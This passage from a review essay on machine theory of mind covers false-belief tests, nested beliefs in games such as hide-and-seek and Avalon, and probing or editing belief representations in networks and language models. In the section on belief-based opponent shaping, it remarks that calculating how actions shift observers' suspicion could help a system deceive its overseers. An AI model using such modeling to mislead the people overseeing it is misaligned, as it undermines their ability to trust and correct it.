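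ROTE's programs can also contain goals and beliefs under other names. One of the hand-written agents finds the shortest path to a blue block, picks it up and carries it to another blue block. A program that predicts this agent by searching for the same path represents the outcome that the agent's movements serve, which is enough for goal attribution in Butterfill and Apperly's sense. A program for the two-box opponent could store the place where the opponent last saw the red token, which would be a registration. Jha, Huang and colleagues suggest that if beliefs are dispositions to act, inferring a program's internal states is equivalent to inferring beliefs. Their results show that an observer can predict routine behavior in a new environment without representing mental states. For goal-directed behavior, someone would have to read the programs to see what they represent, though programs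 are easier to read than neural networks.

### When modeling an opponent pays

Agents trained only for reward have no reason to represent an opponent unless doing so increases their reward. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that it helps to train agents with varied opponents without telling them which one they are playing. Their agents played 100-round games of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed opponent defined by five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round.

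The agents learned to cooperate with each other, but they ended up defecting if the researchers told them which opponent they were facing or trained them only against one other learner. Weis and colleagues explain that an agent facing varied, unidentified opponents must work out how to respond from their play, so it adapts within a game. Other learners can exploit that adaptation, and when two agents try to exploit each other this way, they push each other toward cooperation. But the fixed opponents had no goals or beliefs to represent, and an agent could estimate their five numbers by counting.

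Information about an opponent also has to be useful. Mon-Williams and colleagues found that when they made the agent faster, it tended to settle on a policy that didn't depend on its partner. *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* (Petran and Edelkamp, 2027) measured how useful it is to know an opponent's goal. In the game, two agents compete for food on a grid where fog hides everything beyond a short distance. One version of the learner had a module that predicted where the opponent was heading. Petran and Edelkamp trained this module on records of where opponents had ended up, so the learner didn't develop a representation of the opponent's goal by itself.

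On a map with scattered food and thick fog, the learner collected 0.64 more items of food per game with the module when it played the opponent it had trained with. The gain was 0.31 against another food-seeking opponent that was new to the learner, although the module had trained on that opponent's games. Against an opponent that tracked the learner to take the food near it, the gain was 0.12, well within the variation between training runs. Petran and Edelkamp explain that a tracker's target is the learner itself, so predicting that target tells the learner little it doesn't already know. On a map with plentiful food, the gain mostly disappeared when training went well, because a lost item was easy to replace.

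These figures come from three training runs per setting. The researchers also blanked out the module's predictions after training. In thick fog, the learner then did worse against its training opponent than a learner trained without the module, which suggests that it had relied on the predictions. Part of the drop may have come from the unfamiliar blank input.

An agent may also need to keep track of an opponent that it can't always see. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave their agents "belief networks" that estimate where a hidden partner is and how it tends to behave. These networks represent the agent's own beliefs about its partner, not what the partner believes.

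Together, these studies suggest that training produces a representation of a trait when the trait varies between opponents, affects the agent's reward, and can't be inferred from the current scene alone. In Mon-Williams and colleagues' kitchens, that trait was speed. By the same reasoning, an agent has little reason to represent mistaken beliefs unless it meets opponents whose mistakes can lower or raise its reward. Even then, it could learn a separate rule for each kind of opponent instead of representing their beliefs.

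### Wanting blue and missing the swap

To check for separate rules, researchers can hold out a combination of a familiar goal and a familiar belief. Suppose the red token starts in the left box and the blue one in the right, and then someone swaps them. Some opponents see the swap and others are facing away. The observer can infer which color each opponent wants from earlier rounds in which nothing moved. Training includes opponents that want red and see the swap, want red and miss it, or want blue and see it. Opponents that want blue and miss the swap appear only in the test.

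| | Sees the swap | Misses the swap |
|---|---|---|
| **Wants red** | Opens right (training) | Opens left (training) |
| **Wants blue** | Opens left (training) | Opens right (test only) |

As before, opponents open the box they intend to nine times out of ten. In the test, an observer that combines the goal with the belief gives "right" a probability of 0.9. An observer with the rule "opponents that miss a swap go left" gives it 0.1, although that rule worked throughout training. An observer with the rule "opponents that want blue go left when the tokens are swapped" also gives it 0.1.

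An observer that treats the two cues as independent evidence does even worse. The odds of "right" are 9 to 1 for an opponent that wants red and sees the swap. Missing the swap divides those odds by 81, and so does wanting blue. Dividing by 81 for each gives odds of 9/(81 × 81), or 1 to 729, a probability of about 0.1%.

An observer can still pass by using the simple rule that opponents who miss a swap do the opposite of what they would otherwise do. Researchers can rule this out by adding a third box and moving the tokens in different ways, so that "the opposite" no longer identifies a single box. An observer that combines goals with beliefs can still predict the opponent's choice from the wanted token's old location.

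Testing an observer on a held-out combination of a familiar goal and a familiar belief is more informative than testing it on stronger kinds of novelty. An agent may cope with a new kitchen because it avoids collisions, without modeling its partner. An observer that models minds well may fail with a new kind of agent because that agent plans in an unfamiliar way. When the goal and the belief are both familiar, failure suggests that the observer doesn't represent them separately or can't combine them. Success shows that it can combine an opponent's goal with what that opponent last saw. That is enough for goal attribution in the sense of representing an outcome, and for limited tracking of beliefs, but an observer that only tracks registrations would also pass.

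Researchers could run a test like this in Mon-Williams and colleagues' kitchen environments if the partners chose their own jobs, remembered what they had seen and sometimes missed a change.

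## What do beliefs about beliefs add?

An agent can be mistaken about what somebody else believes, as well as about where a token is. In 1985, Josef Perner and Heinz Wimmer told children aged five to ten a story in which John and Mary see an ice-cream van in the park. The van then moves to the church. John and Mary each find this out separately, so John doesn't know that Mary knows. The children were asked where John thinks Mary has gone for her ice cream. The correct answer is the park, and to work it out a child has to represent what John believes about Mary's belief. Children began to manage this at about six or seven, a few years after the age at which they pass the Sally and Anne test.

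A *second-order belief* is a belief about what another agent believes about someone's beliefs or choices. Such beliefs are common in games because players try to predict each other. For example, a seeker may think the hider expects her to look behind the tree. Papers number these beliefs differently, some starting from zero, so numbering the players is clearer. A level-0 player attributes no mental states to its opponent, a level-1 player models its opponent as a level-0 player, and so on.

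### Models inside models

The standard mathematical description of a single agent like the one in Murphy's maze is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. In a POMDP, any other agent is just part of the environment's noise. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, introduced the *interactive POMDP*, in which an agent also has beliefs about models of its opponent. They build it up in levels:

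IS₀ = S, and ISₗ = S × Mₗ₋₁ for l ≥ 1

Here S is the set of possible states of the world, and Mₗ₋₁ is the set of possible models of the opponent up to level l − 1. A level-0 belief is a probability distribution over S alone. A level-2 belief is a distribution over pairs of a world state and a model of an opponent that may have level-1 beliefs of its own. Some models are "intentional", meaning they attribute beliefs, preferences and rational choice to the opponent. Others, such as fictitious play, are "subintentional". An agent of this kind can therefore treat a behavior rule and a belief attribution as rival hypotheses about the same opponent.

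In Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's example, one door hides a prize and the other a tiger. On each turn, an agent can open a door, with a reward of 10 for the prize or −100 for the tiger, or listen for a growl, with a reward of −1. It hears the growl from the correct side 85% of the time. Whenever anyone opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side, and everything the agents have heard is out of date. An agent therefore has reason to predict when its opponent will open a door.

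An opponent that looks only one turn ahead should open a door only if it is more than 90% sure where the tiger is, because at exactly 90% the expected result is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, the same as listening. One growl makes it 85% sure, and two from the same side make it 97% sure. Two growls come from the same side with probability 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745. A level-1 agent that models this opponent's beliefs therefore expects it to listen for two turns and open a door on the third with probability 0.745. A level-0 agent that treats the opponent as noise expects the same chance of it opening a door on every turn, which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi set at 0.2.

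To update its beliefs, the higher-level agent has to work out what the opponent probably observed and how that would change the opponent's beliefs. The computation grows exponentially with the number of levels. With M models at each level, solving a level-l problem means solving on the order of Mˡ ordinary POMDPs, so ten models and three levels require about a thousand. The nesting also has to stop at a finite level, because no computer can finish modeling an opponent that models it in return without limit, so every such agent can meet an opponent too sophisticated for it to predict.

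### Seven times out of ten

In a simple form of hide-and-seek, a hider and a seeker each choose place 0 or place 1 at the same time. The seeker wins a point from the hider if they choose the same place and loses one if they don't. Suppose that in seven of the first ten rounds the seeker chose place 1.

| Player | What it expects | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Level-0 hider | The seeker will look at 1 with probability 0.7 | Hides at 0 |
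| Level-1 seeker | The hider expects 0.7, so it will hide at 0 | Looks at 0 |
| Level-2 hider | The seeker thinks the hider expects 0.7, so it will look at 0 | Hides at 1 |

A level-3 seeker would foresee this and look at 1, and the choices would go on alternating.

These players assume that their opponent is exactly one level below them. *A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) also describes a version in which a player assigns probabilities to all lower levels, using a Poisson distribution whose mean is the average level in the population. If that average is 1.5, a level-2 hider assigns a probability of 0.4 to a level-0 seeker, which keeps to its habit, and 0.6 to a level-1 seeker. It expects the seeker to look at 1 with probability 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.28, so it still hides at 1.

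With only two places to choose from, players at different levels often make the same choice. The level-3 seeker looks in place 1, and so does a seeker that habitually looks there. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) points out that the standard games don't guarantee that different depths of reasoning lead to different actions, and it gives a condition that a game must meet to guarantee this.

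Simple rules can also match the recursive players' choices. A player using *win-stay, lose-shift* repeats a choice that won and changes one that lost, so it needs to remember only the last round. If the seeker looked at 1 in round ten and the hider was at 0, a seeker using this rule looks at 0 in round eleven, as a level-1 seeker would. If the hider is still at 0 and gets caught, a hider using the same rule moves to 1 in round twelve, as the level-2 hider would.

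Longer records help less than one might hope. In *The Social Bayesian Brain*, Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014) programmed recursive players called *k-ToM*, where k is the level. They then tried to predict each program's choices with a behavior rule, a weighted sum of both players' past choices. The rule was right 86% of the time for the simplest program, and its accuracy fell to 72% as the level rose. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

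A player can also do without any model of its opponent. If the hider chooses between the two places at random with equal probability, the seeker wins half the rounds on average, however deeply it reasons. This is the game's *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither player can gain by changing its strategy alone. The hider gives up the 0.4 points per round that it could win from a seeker with a 70% habit. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes equilibrium as the limit of infinitely deep reasoning, but in this game a player can follow the equilibrium strategy by flipping a coin. Poker programs such as Libratus also beat professionals by staying close to an equilibrium, so skillful bluffing is poor evidence that a program represents what its opponents believe.

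To detect a nested belief, researchers have to change what one player believes about the other while keeping the rounds the same. Suppose a screen hid five of the seeker's ten choices from the hider, all of them 1s. The hider saw the seeker look at 1 in only two of the other five rounds, so it expects the seeker to look at 1 with probability 0.4 and hides there. A seeker that tracks the hider's belief looks at 1, but a seeker with the rule "the hider goes where I have looked less often" looks at 0, because it has looked at 1 in seven of the ten rounds.

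Now suppose the hider later watches a recording of the rounds it missed. The seeker may or may not know about the recording.

| Does the seeker know about the recording? | What the seeker thinks the hider expects | Seeker looks at | Level-2 hider hides at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| No | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |

The hider has seen the same ten rounds in both cases, so it can't work out what to do from a count of the seeker's past choices. The second case has the structure of the John and Mary story, because the seeker is wrong about what the hider believes. As with ordinary false-belief tests, the recording must be new to the network.

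### Scoring play, forecasts and beliefs separately

Xie and colleagues used k-ToM programs as opponents for language models. The researchers can read the programs' beliefs as numbers, so in every round they know q, the probability that the program will choose 1, and b, the probability that the program assigns to the language model choosing 1. They can therefore separately score the model's payoff, its forecast of q, and its report of b, which expresses a second-order belief. The score for forecasts and reports is the mean squared error, and a useful baseline is the error from always answering 0.5.

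After training on the best replies in recorded games, Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, did better against a level-2 program. Its average payoff per 50-round match rose from −13.5 to +2.3 points as seeker and from −14.4 to −1.2 as hider. Its win rate as seeker rose from about 36% of rounds to 52%. Random choices would win 50%, so the training mostly brought the model from losing to roughly even. The model may have learned something about its opponent or just become harder to predict.

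Xie and colleagues trained a second version of the model to name the opponent's strategy and likely next action before choosing. It also played better than before, but its reports of b were less accurate than the constant guess, with an error of 0.0161 compared with 0.0105. The error in its forecasts of q fell from 0.168 to 0.131, which was still much worse than the constant guess at 0.052. These figures come from only six recorded matches. The constant guess is also hard to beat on beliefs, because the programs' expectations were typically only about 0.1 away from 0.5.

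The model's written reasoning could be misleading too. In one set of games before training, the model always took the action it had just named as best. But when it played as seeker, that action followed from its own prediction of the opponent in only 394 of 1,000 decisions. Another version, trained by reinforcement learning, learned to exploit the simple win-stay, lose-shift rule, winning 38.3 points per match against it as seeker, but won only 1.0 against the level-2 program, which was modeling it.

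GPT-5.4, a much larger model, could carry out the recursion when the researchers gave it the program's exact rules. Its forecasts were then within 0.001 of the correct probability in 52 of 54 decisions. Without the rules, its belief reports were worse than the constant guess, with an error of 0.027 against 0.013. When the researchers supplied the correct value of b, GPT-5.4 chose the best action in 52 of 54 decisions (96.3%), compared with 36 (66.7%) when it relied on its own report. Values taken from other matches led to much worse choices than correct ones, so the content of the belief mattered.

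This suggests that GPT-5.4 was better at using a belief about its opponent's expectations than at inferring one from play. But Xie and colleagues acknowledge that a simple rule would be enough to use such a belief. A seeker that learns the hider expects it at 1 only has to look at 0. Newer models have overtaken both GPT-5.4 and Qwen2.5-7B, so the scores don't show what the best language models can do now. There is still reason to score the three abilities separately, because in a game with two choices, any forecast on the correct side of 0.5 leads to the best reply, however far it is from the true probability.

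Other recent work looks for levels of reasoning in language models' choices. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players* reports that larger models reason at deeper levels, but each stays at one level throughout a repeated game. People, by contrast, adapt their depth to the opponent they think they are facing, according to research reviewed in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026). In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms*, the models' stated beliefs about their opponents were consistent with their actions at almost every depth. The researchers found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose sound best replies at each step but made errors because it misjudged how many steps it needed. A model can make that kind of mistake in any long calculation, even one that isn't about minds.

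### Networks with a place for nested beliefs

Interactive POMDPs take too much computation to solve exactly in most games. In *Neural Recursive Belief States in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Moreno, Hughes and colleagues trained neural networks to approximate the nested beliefs instead. Each agent learned to estimate the state of the game from its own observations. Some agents also learned to estimate what their opponent would estimate. To create the training target for this second estimate, the researchers ran the opponent's observations through the agent's own estimator after the game. The agent therefore learned to predict what it would have believed in the opponent's place.

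In one game, two players walked around a grid collecting rocks, papers and scissors, and each wanted to hold whatever beat the other's collection. Agents that estimated the state did better than agents with no such model, and agents that also estimated the opponent's beliefs did better still. An agent trained to predict the opponent's actions and observations did poorly. But the researchers had designed the belief networks to estimate how many rocks, papers and scissors each player held, and those counts decide the game. The result therefore may not mean that modeling beliefs is more useful than predicting behavior.

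Moreno and colleagues also used a version of the tiger game to show why a single guess can't represent someone's belief. Player 1 listens at the doors, and half the time a growl reveals where the tiger is. Player 2 hears whether there was a growl but not which side it came from, and has to predict whether Player 1 will open a door or keep listening. If Player 2 represents only one guess that Player 1 might make about the tiger, that guess is "left" half the time whether or not there was a growl, so it can't show how sure Player 1 is. Ten guesses can, because all ten are the same after a growl, while after silence the chance that all ten are "left" is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. Agents that learned from ten guesses solved the game, but agents that learned from one failed.

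However, the researchers gave Player 2's policy only these guesses as input. A policy that received the sound directly could succeed with the rule "after a growl, Player 1 opens a door". The networks in both games have nested beliefs because their designers built in a part to represent them and supplied the training targets. Whether training for reward alone would produce them is a separate question.

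### Grading poker players' notes

Lin and Hou (2026), in *Readable Minds*, looked for recursion in what agents write. In each of 20 sessions, three copies of the language model Claude Sonnet 4 played up to 100 hands of poker against one another. In half the sessions, the agents could keep notes between hands. A language model then graded the notes from 0 to 5. A note that called an opponent "aggressive" was at level 2, and a prediction of what an opponent would do in a certain situation was at level 3. Level 5 required a model of the opponent's model of the agent, as in "He's adapted to my 3-bets so I need to flat more". (A 3-bet is a re-raise, and to flat is to call without raising.)

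Sessions with notes reached about level 3 in the summary table, though the text also describes individual notes at level 5. Every session without notes scored 0. Lin and Hou conclude that memory is both necessary and sufficient for behavior resembling theory of mind. But they graded the contents of the files agents wrote, and they forbade the agents without notes to write any files, so those agents would have scored 0 however they reasoned about their opponents during a hand. The same problem affects the finding that only agents with notes bluffed because they expected a particular opponent to fold, if the notes are the evidence for that expectation.

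GPT-4o largely agreed with the grades, but it read the same sentences. A program that only searched for phrases such as "when … then" came within one level of the original grade 88% of the time. The notes were also a poor guide to the opponents. Of 56 labels, 31 (55.4%) were right about the direction in which an opponent differed from the others, which is not significantly better than chance. Some evidence suggests that the notes affected play. Agents changed their behavior about twice as much after first labeling an opponent as agents without notes did at arbitrary points, but the difference was not significant in one of the statistical tests.

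The grades therefore measure how elaborately the agents wrote about one another. A level-5 note describes a nested belief, but a language model trained on poker advice could write the same note about almost anyone. To check whether the note was true, someone would have to compare it with what the opponent expected, as Xie and colleagues could do with their simulated players.

### When the opponent is modeling you

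An agent can attribute mental states without attributing beliefs about beliefs. If it represents Sally's belief about the chocolate, it represents a mental state, even though that belief isn't about another mind. A criterion that required nested beliefs would rule that most four-year-olds don't attribute mental states. The level-1 seeker attributes only one belief to the hider, that the seeker will probably look at 1, which is no more nested than Sally's belief that the chocolate is in the basket. Only the level-2 hider has to attribute a belief about a belief.

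Nor is nesting sufficient, because a programmer can write it in a few lines. The algorithm of Yang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Efficient Detection and Optimal Response against Sophisticated Opponents*, keeps two lists of probabilities. One covers the strategies that the opponent might use. The other covers the strategies that the opponent might expect from the agent. The algorithm works out the opponent's best reply to the second list, then combines this prediction with the first list, using a weight c between 0 and 1. The predicted strategy j gets the probability

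P(j) = (1 − c) × β(j) + c

where β(j) is its probability in the first list. Every other strategy keeps 1 − c of its original probability. If the first list gives the hider a 0.4 chance of hiding at 0, the nested prediction is also 0, and c is 0.5, then the combined probability is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.7. The weight rises while the agent's results are improving and falls when they get worse.

The k-ToM programs are compact too. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, the level-2 program's entire changing state is 37 numbers. Under the looser definition, this program has a theory of mind because it has a variable for what its opponent expects and uses that variable to predict what the opponent will do. That makes it a good positive control for tests of nested belief. But the beliefs it can attribute all concern how players choose between 0 and 1, so it could never represent Sally's belief about the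 chocolate. How deeply an agent can nest beliefs is separate from how many things those beliefs can be about, and Butterfill and Apperly's distinction between registration and belief depends on the range of things.

Beliefs about beliefs are useful when an opponent's choice depends on what it expects the agent to do. In an earlier paper, *Theory of Mind*, Devaine and colleagues observe that a player has no reason to go beyond level 0 if the other player's actions can't affect it. ToMnet only watched, so the agents it observed had no reason to form beliefs about it. By contrast, a pedestrian's decision to step out in front of a driverless car at a junction depends on whether she expects the car to stop.

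Devaine and colleagues found some evidence that this kind of reasoning helps people. Their 26 participants played 60 rounds against each of four programs: a random one with a 65% bias toward one option, and k-ToM programs of levels 0, 1 and 2. They did this once as hide-and-seek, believing they were playing against people, and once as a choice between two slot machines. The feedback worked the same way in both versions. On average, participants finished 1.79 points ahead in hide-and-seek and 1.28 behind with the slot machines, which is roughly 31 wins in 60 rounds for hide-and-seek and 29 for the slot machines. This small difference was statistically significant. It disappeared against the biased random program, which had no beliefs to model, so it is unlikely that participants did better only because they tried harder when they thought their opponents were human.

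Agents can also use nested beliefs to influence what others think. Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping*, trained agents for games with secret roles, including Avalon, in which two spies try to pass as loyal members of a team of five. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 0.5 chance that a player is a spy. The player then does something that spies do 20% of the time and loyal members 60% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the observer's suspicion should fall to (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.25. Sane and colleagues' agents calculate such changes in advance and learn which ones help them win. (The same calculation could help a system deceive the people overseeing it.)

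In Avalon, agents trained without this method won 34% of games, and agents with a fixed reward for misleading observers won 24%. With the method, agents that used their own view of the game as a stand-in for everyone else's won 36% when they looked one step ahead, while agents that estimated each observer's view separately won 56%. The standard errors are about 11 and 5 percentage points, and the agents had trained alongside their opponents, so they might do worse against opponents they hadn't trained with. Separate estimates plausibly help in this game because a spy wants its partner to recognize it and the other three players to trust it. Longer chains of beliefs may add little. Yang, Hao and colleagues cite earlier simulations in which reasoning beyond level 2 brought no further benefit.

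## Does changing the represented goal or belief change the prediction correctly?

A spy in Avalon who tries to look loyal is trying to change what the other players believe, which takes more than predicting what they will do. Ho, Saxe and Cushman (2022) argue in *Planning with Theory of Mind* that researchers have neglected this use of theory of mind. Most classic papers treat it as a way to predict people, but people also use their understanding of minds to plan, which requires knowing what causes what, for example when they work out how to cheer up a friend.

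### The food truck

In Ho and colleagues' main example, Harold usually buys his lunch from a Lebanese food truck. This morning he saw it in the north lot, but it has since moved to the south lot. His friend Grace can predict that he will go north by reasoning that he wants Lebanese food and, having seen the truck in the north lot, believes it is still there. But she could also use a rule she has learned from watching him, that he goes wherever he last saw the truck. The rule passes the false-belief test. It is a *predictive model*, which records what tends to occur with or after what. A *causal model* also represents how changing one thing affects another.

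The difference matters if Grace wants to help Harold. Suppose he uses the south door of their building only when the truck is in the south lot. His using that door then predicts very well that he will go to the south lot. But if Grace talks him into using it today, he will walk out and turn north, because he still thinks the truck is in the north lot. In the usual notation, P(south lot | south door) is close to 1, while P(south lot | do(south door)) is close to 0, where "do" means that someone made the event happen. Grace should instead get him to look out of the south window, because he can see the truck from there.

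Now suppose Grace doesn't want their officemate Luke to find the truck. She can announce that there are free T-shirts in the south lot. Harold and Luke will both believe her, but only Harold wants a T-shirt, so only he will go there and find the truck. Grace is unlikely to find this plan in a record of past lunches.

A skeptic can accept that Grace has a causal model and still deny that it is about minds. The window plan works equally well if she thinks that a clear line of gaze to food makes people walk toward it, which is Lurz's behavior reader with an added causal link. The T-shirt plan is harder to explain this way because there are no T-shirts for Harold to see or register. Grace has to represent something closer to a belief, as with the lie about a second red token.

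### Influence by habit

People can also influence one another without either kind of model. If Harold smiles whenever Grace uses a certain phrase, and she enjoys his smile, she may start using that phrase more often around him. Ho and colleagues call this a *habit*, an action chosen because it has worked before, without predicting what will follow. A plan can also become a habit. If Grace has to direct Harold to the truck every day, she will soon do it without thinking about what he believes.

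Ho and colleagues call predictive models and habits "siloed" because Grace can use a predictive model only to anticipate what Harold will do, and a habit only to choose her own action. She can use a theory of mind for both, but it takes more computation, so Ho and colleagues expect people to rely on it mainly in new situations.

Agents trained by reward are especially likely to acquire habits. Suppose an agent in the two-box room earns points when its opponent opens the wrong box. It may learn to move the token whenever the opponent faces away, simply because doing so has earned points before. An onlooker would see it creating false beliefs, but the agent needn't represent any beliefs. It can also learn more than Grace could by only watching Harold, because it sees the effects of its own actions. Success at influencing others is therefore good evidence of theory of mind only if the agent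 has never had the chance to learn that particular behavior.

*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of planning with a game in which players had to infer what someone believed and wanted in order to persuade them. People did 11% better than o1-preview, a language model that newer ones have since overtaken. But o1-preview did better than people when the players already knew the other party's preferences, so its weakness was probably in inferring those preferences, not in planning.

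### Editing one variable at a time

Grace imagines changing Harold's belief and works out what he would do. A researcher can do something similar with an observer network by altering whatever seems to encode the opponent's belief and checking whether the predicted action changes as it should.

The best-known experiment of this kind involved a board game rather than a mind. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes how Li and colleagues trained a small network in 2023 to predict legal moves in Othello from lists of moves, without ever showing it a board. They could still read the position of every piece from the network's activations. When they edited this internal board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board instead of the real one.

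For an opponent, the test needs two variables. Suppose the red token starts in the left box and the blue one in the right, and someone swaps them while an opponent that wants red is facing away. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the observer is certain that the opponent missed the swap. It gives "left" a probability of 0.9. The researcher then edits the belief, the goal, or both:

| Edit | Goal variable | Belief variable | Correct probability of "left" | If each edit only pushes toward "right" |
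|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Wants red | Red on left | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Belief only | Wants red | Red on right | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Goal only | Wants blue | Red on left | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Both | Wants blue | Red on right | 0.9 | About 0.001 |

Either edit alone is weak evidence that the agent represents a goal or belief, because the edit may have simply pushed a code for the opponent's next move toward "right". Combining the edits, as in the last row, distinguishes the two explanations. An opponent that wants blue and thinks blue is on the left should go left, so the second edit should undo the effect of the first. If both edits only pushed the predicted move toward "right", their effects would add up instead.

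Editing the opponent's belief should leave the network's other representations unchanged. If the edit also changes where the network represents the red token, the researcher has edited the network's own representation of the world. The edit should also affect the network's later inferences. Suppose the network initially assigns a probability of 0.5 to each color the opponent might want, red or blue. If the belief variable is set to "red on left" and the opponent opens the left box, the network should then assign a probability of 0.9 to the opponent wanting red. If the variable is set to "red on right", the same action should lead it to assign 0.9 to the opponent wanting blue.

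Wu, Schulz and Saxe (2024), in *How to Change a Mind*, point out another pattern to look for. To make someone do something new, you have to supply both the belief and the desire, but to stop them you only have to remove one. Anne will go to the post office only if she thinks it is open and has something to send. To keep her at home, you can tell her it is closed or mail her package for her.

Wu and colleagues told people stories about animals and snacks and asked whether changing one of these states would be enough to cause or prevent an action. Adults chose to change both in 89% of cases when causing an action and 53% when preventing one. Children aged eight to ten showed a similar difference (94% and 63%). Those aged five to seven did not (78% and 74%), although most children pass false-belief tests by five. The animals could apparently see all the snacks, so people could also have answered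 correctly by assuming that animals go to the best snack available. The pattern is more useful inside a network, where the researcher edits the represented belief without moving any snacks. If the opponent in the two-box room could also stay where it is, then removing either its represented desire for red or its represented belief that red is on the left should stop the network from predicting that it will open the left box. If the opponent is idle and has neither state, the network should make that prediction only when both are added.

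### A network with a belief channel

In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) built a network whose represented goals and beliefs are easy to edit. Its input is the movements of simulated pedestrians who walk to one of 24 destinations, four in each of six categories such as food, study and exercise. Each pedestrian has lasting preferences and a list of the destinations it believes are open. Every destination is in fact open, so the only possible false belief is that one is closed. On each trip, the pedestrian picks a category, then a destination in it that it believes is open, and takes a fairly direct route.

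The network's input is ten of the pedestrian's earlier trips, five recent ones and the current path so far. It uses the earlier trips to estimate the pedestrian's preferences, which Doering and colleagues call desires, and the earlier and recent trips together to estimate which places the pedestrian thinks are closed. For example, someone who used to visit a café every week and has stopped may think it has shut. The part of the network that predicts the destination receives only these two estimates and a summary of the current path. Both estimates must pass through this narrow connection, the *bottleneck*, so a researcher can edit either one and see what the network then predicts.

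Doering and colleagues compared this network with a matched one that learned the same estimates from the same labels but predicted destinations from its full internal summaries of the trips. On new pedestrians with new combinations of false beliefs, the network with the bottleneck predicted the right destination 55.9% of the time when given the whole path, and the matched one 44.9%, where guessing would get about 4%. A hand-built Bayesian observer that assumed direct routes scored 94.2%, but it was barely ahead when only half the path was visible (39.8% to 38.0%).

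The bottleneck didn't always help. In a separate comparison on familiar pedestrians and belief patterns, with five training runs per network, the matched network scored 25.3% and the bottleneck network 19.6%. Doering and colleagues therefore base their argument on the edits rather than on accuracy.

Their edits to desires worked well. Halfway along each path, they replaced the estimated preferences with those typical of another category, for example changing a pedestrian's goal from class to food. The predictions shifted significantly toward the new category in 27 to 30 of the 30 possible category changes, depending on the pedestrians and on how the researchers built the replacement preferences. For new pedestrians, the new category gained an average of 13.5 percentage points when the replacement preferences were an average of the network's own estimates, and about 33 when the researchers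 wrote them by hand.

Editing beliefs had a much weaker effect. For trips to one of the pedestrian's three favorite places, they changed the belief channel so that the pedestrian thought this place was closed and the others in its category were open. The predicted probability of the original destination fell by 1.5 percentage points for familiar pedestrians and 2.4 for new ones. These pedestrians never walk to a place they think is closed, so the correct probability after the edit is zero. The prediction moved in the right direction, and the change was statistically solid for new pedestrians, but it was far too small. The alternatives in the same category gained only about half a percentage point.

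The network may have relied more on the path than on the belief. If a pedestrian is halfway to the library, the path is strong evidence that the pedestrian thinks the library is open, and the edit contradicts that evidence. The belief channel was also unreliable. It classified 76.1% of places correctly, but always answering "open" would have been right about 86% of the time. Its training put extra weight on the rare closed places. When Doering and colleagues added pedestrians who thought that up to half the places were closed, the network relied more on its belief channel.

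They also checked the edits by giving the simulated pedestrian the edited desire or belief and letting it choose again. The network's top prediction matched the pedestrian's new destination in only 6% to 22% of cases. The new destination was among the network's top five predictions in 33% to 47% of cases, which is better than chance.

A version trained without the belief channel stayed within one percentage point of the full network's accuracy, while a version trained without the desire channel did much worse. In most configurations, pedestrians think only three to five of the 24 places are closed, so ignoring beliefs rarely makes an observer's predictions worse. A developer who compared only the accuracy of these networks would have almost no evidence that one of them represented beliefs.

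Doering and colleagues designed the channels and trained them on the pedestrians' true preferences and beliefs. The network is therefore a partial positive control for the editing test. In this network, the test detects the desire variable easily but the belief variable only barely. This result does not establish whether networks develop such variables without being designed to.

Chen, Cova and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning*, trained a model without belief labels to predict what people do during a wildfire. It bases its predictions on six beliefs, such as "my home is in danger", which it infers from what people observed and did. The inferred beliefs tended to agree with what survivors later reported in surveys, and changing them changed the predicted actions. But Chen and colleagues chose the six beliefs in advance and used a language model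 to fix their meanings. The model also computes actions from beliefs alone, so changing the beliefs was almost certain to change the predictions. It has no separate goal that could be held fixed while the beliefs change.

### Beliefs inside language models

Ordinary language models have no built-in belief channel, so researchers have to search for one. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) looked in two small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. The researchers followed each story with a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk" and trained linear probes on the model's *attention heads*, the components that carry information from one word to another. They trained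 one set of probes to predict whether the statement was true, and another to predict whether Noor would think it was true.

Many heads carried the first kind of information, but only a small group in the middle layers carried the second with accuracy above 80%. Zhu and colleagues then shifted the activations of the most informative heads in various directions while the model answered questions. The table shows the effect on Mistral-7B's answers about what the character believes.

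| Direction of the push | Correct when the character saw the change | Correct when the character missed it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% |
| Random | 97% | 33% |
| "The character thinks this is true" | 96% | 30% |
| "This is false in reality", reversed from the truth probe | 84% | 49% |
| "The character thinks this is true, but it is false" | 85% | 66% |

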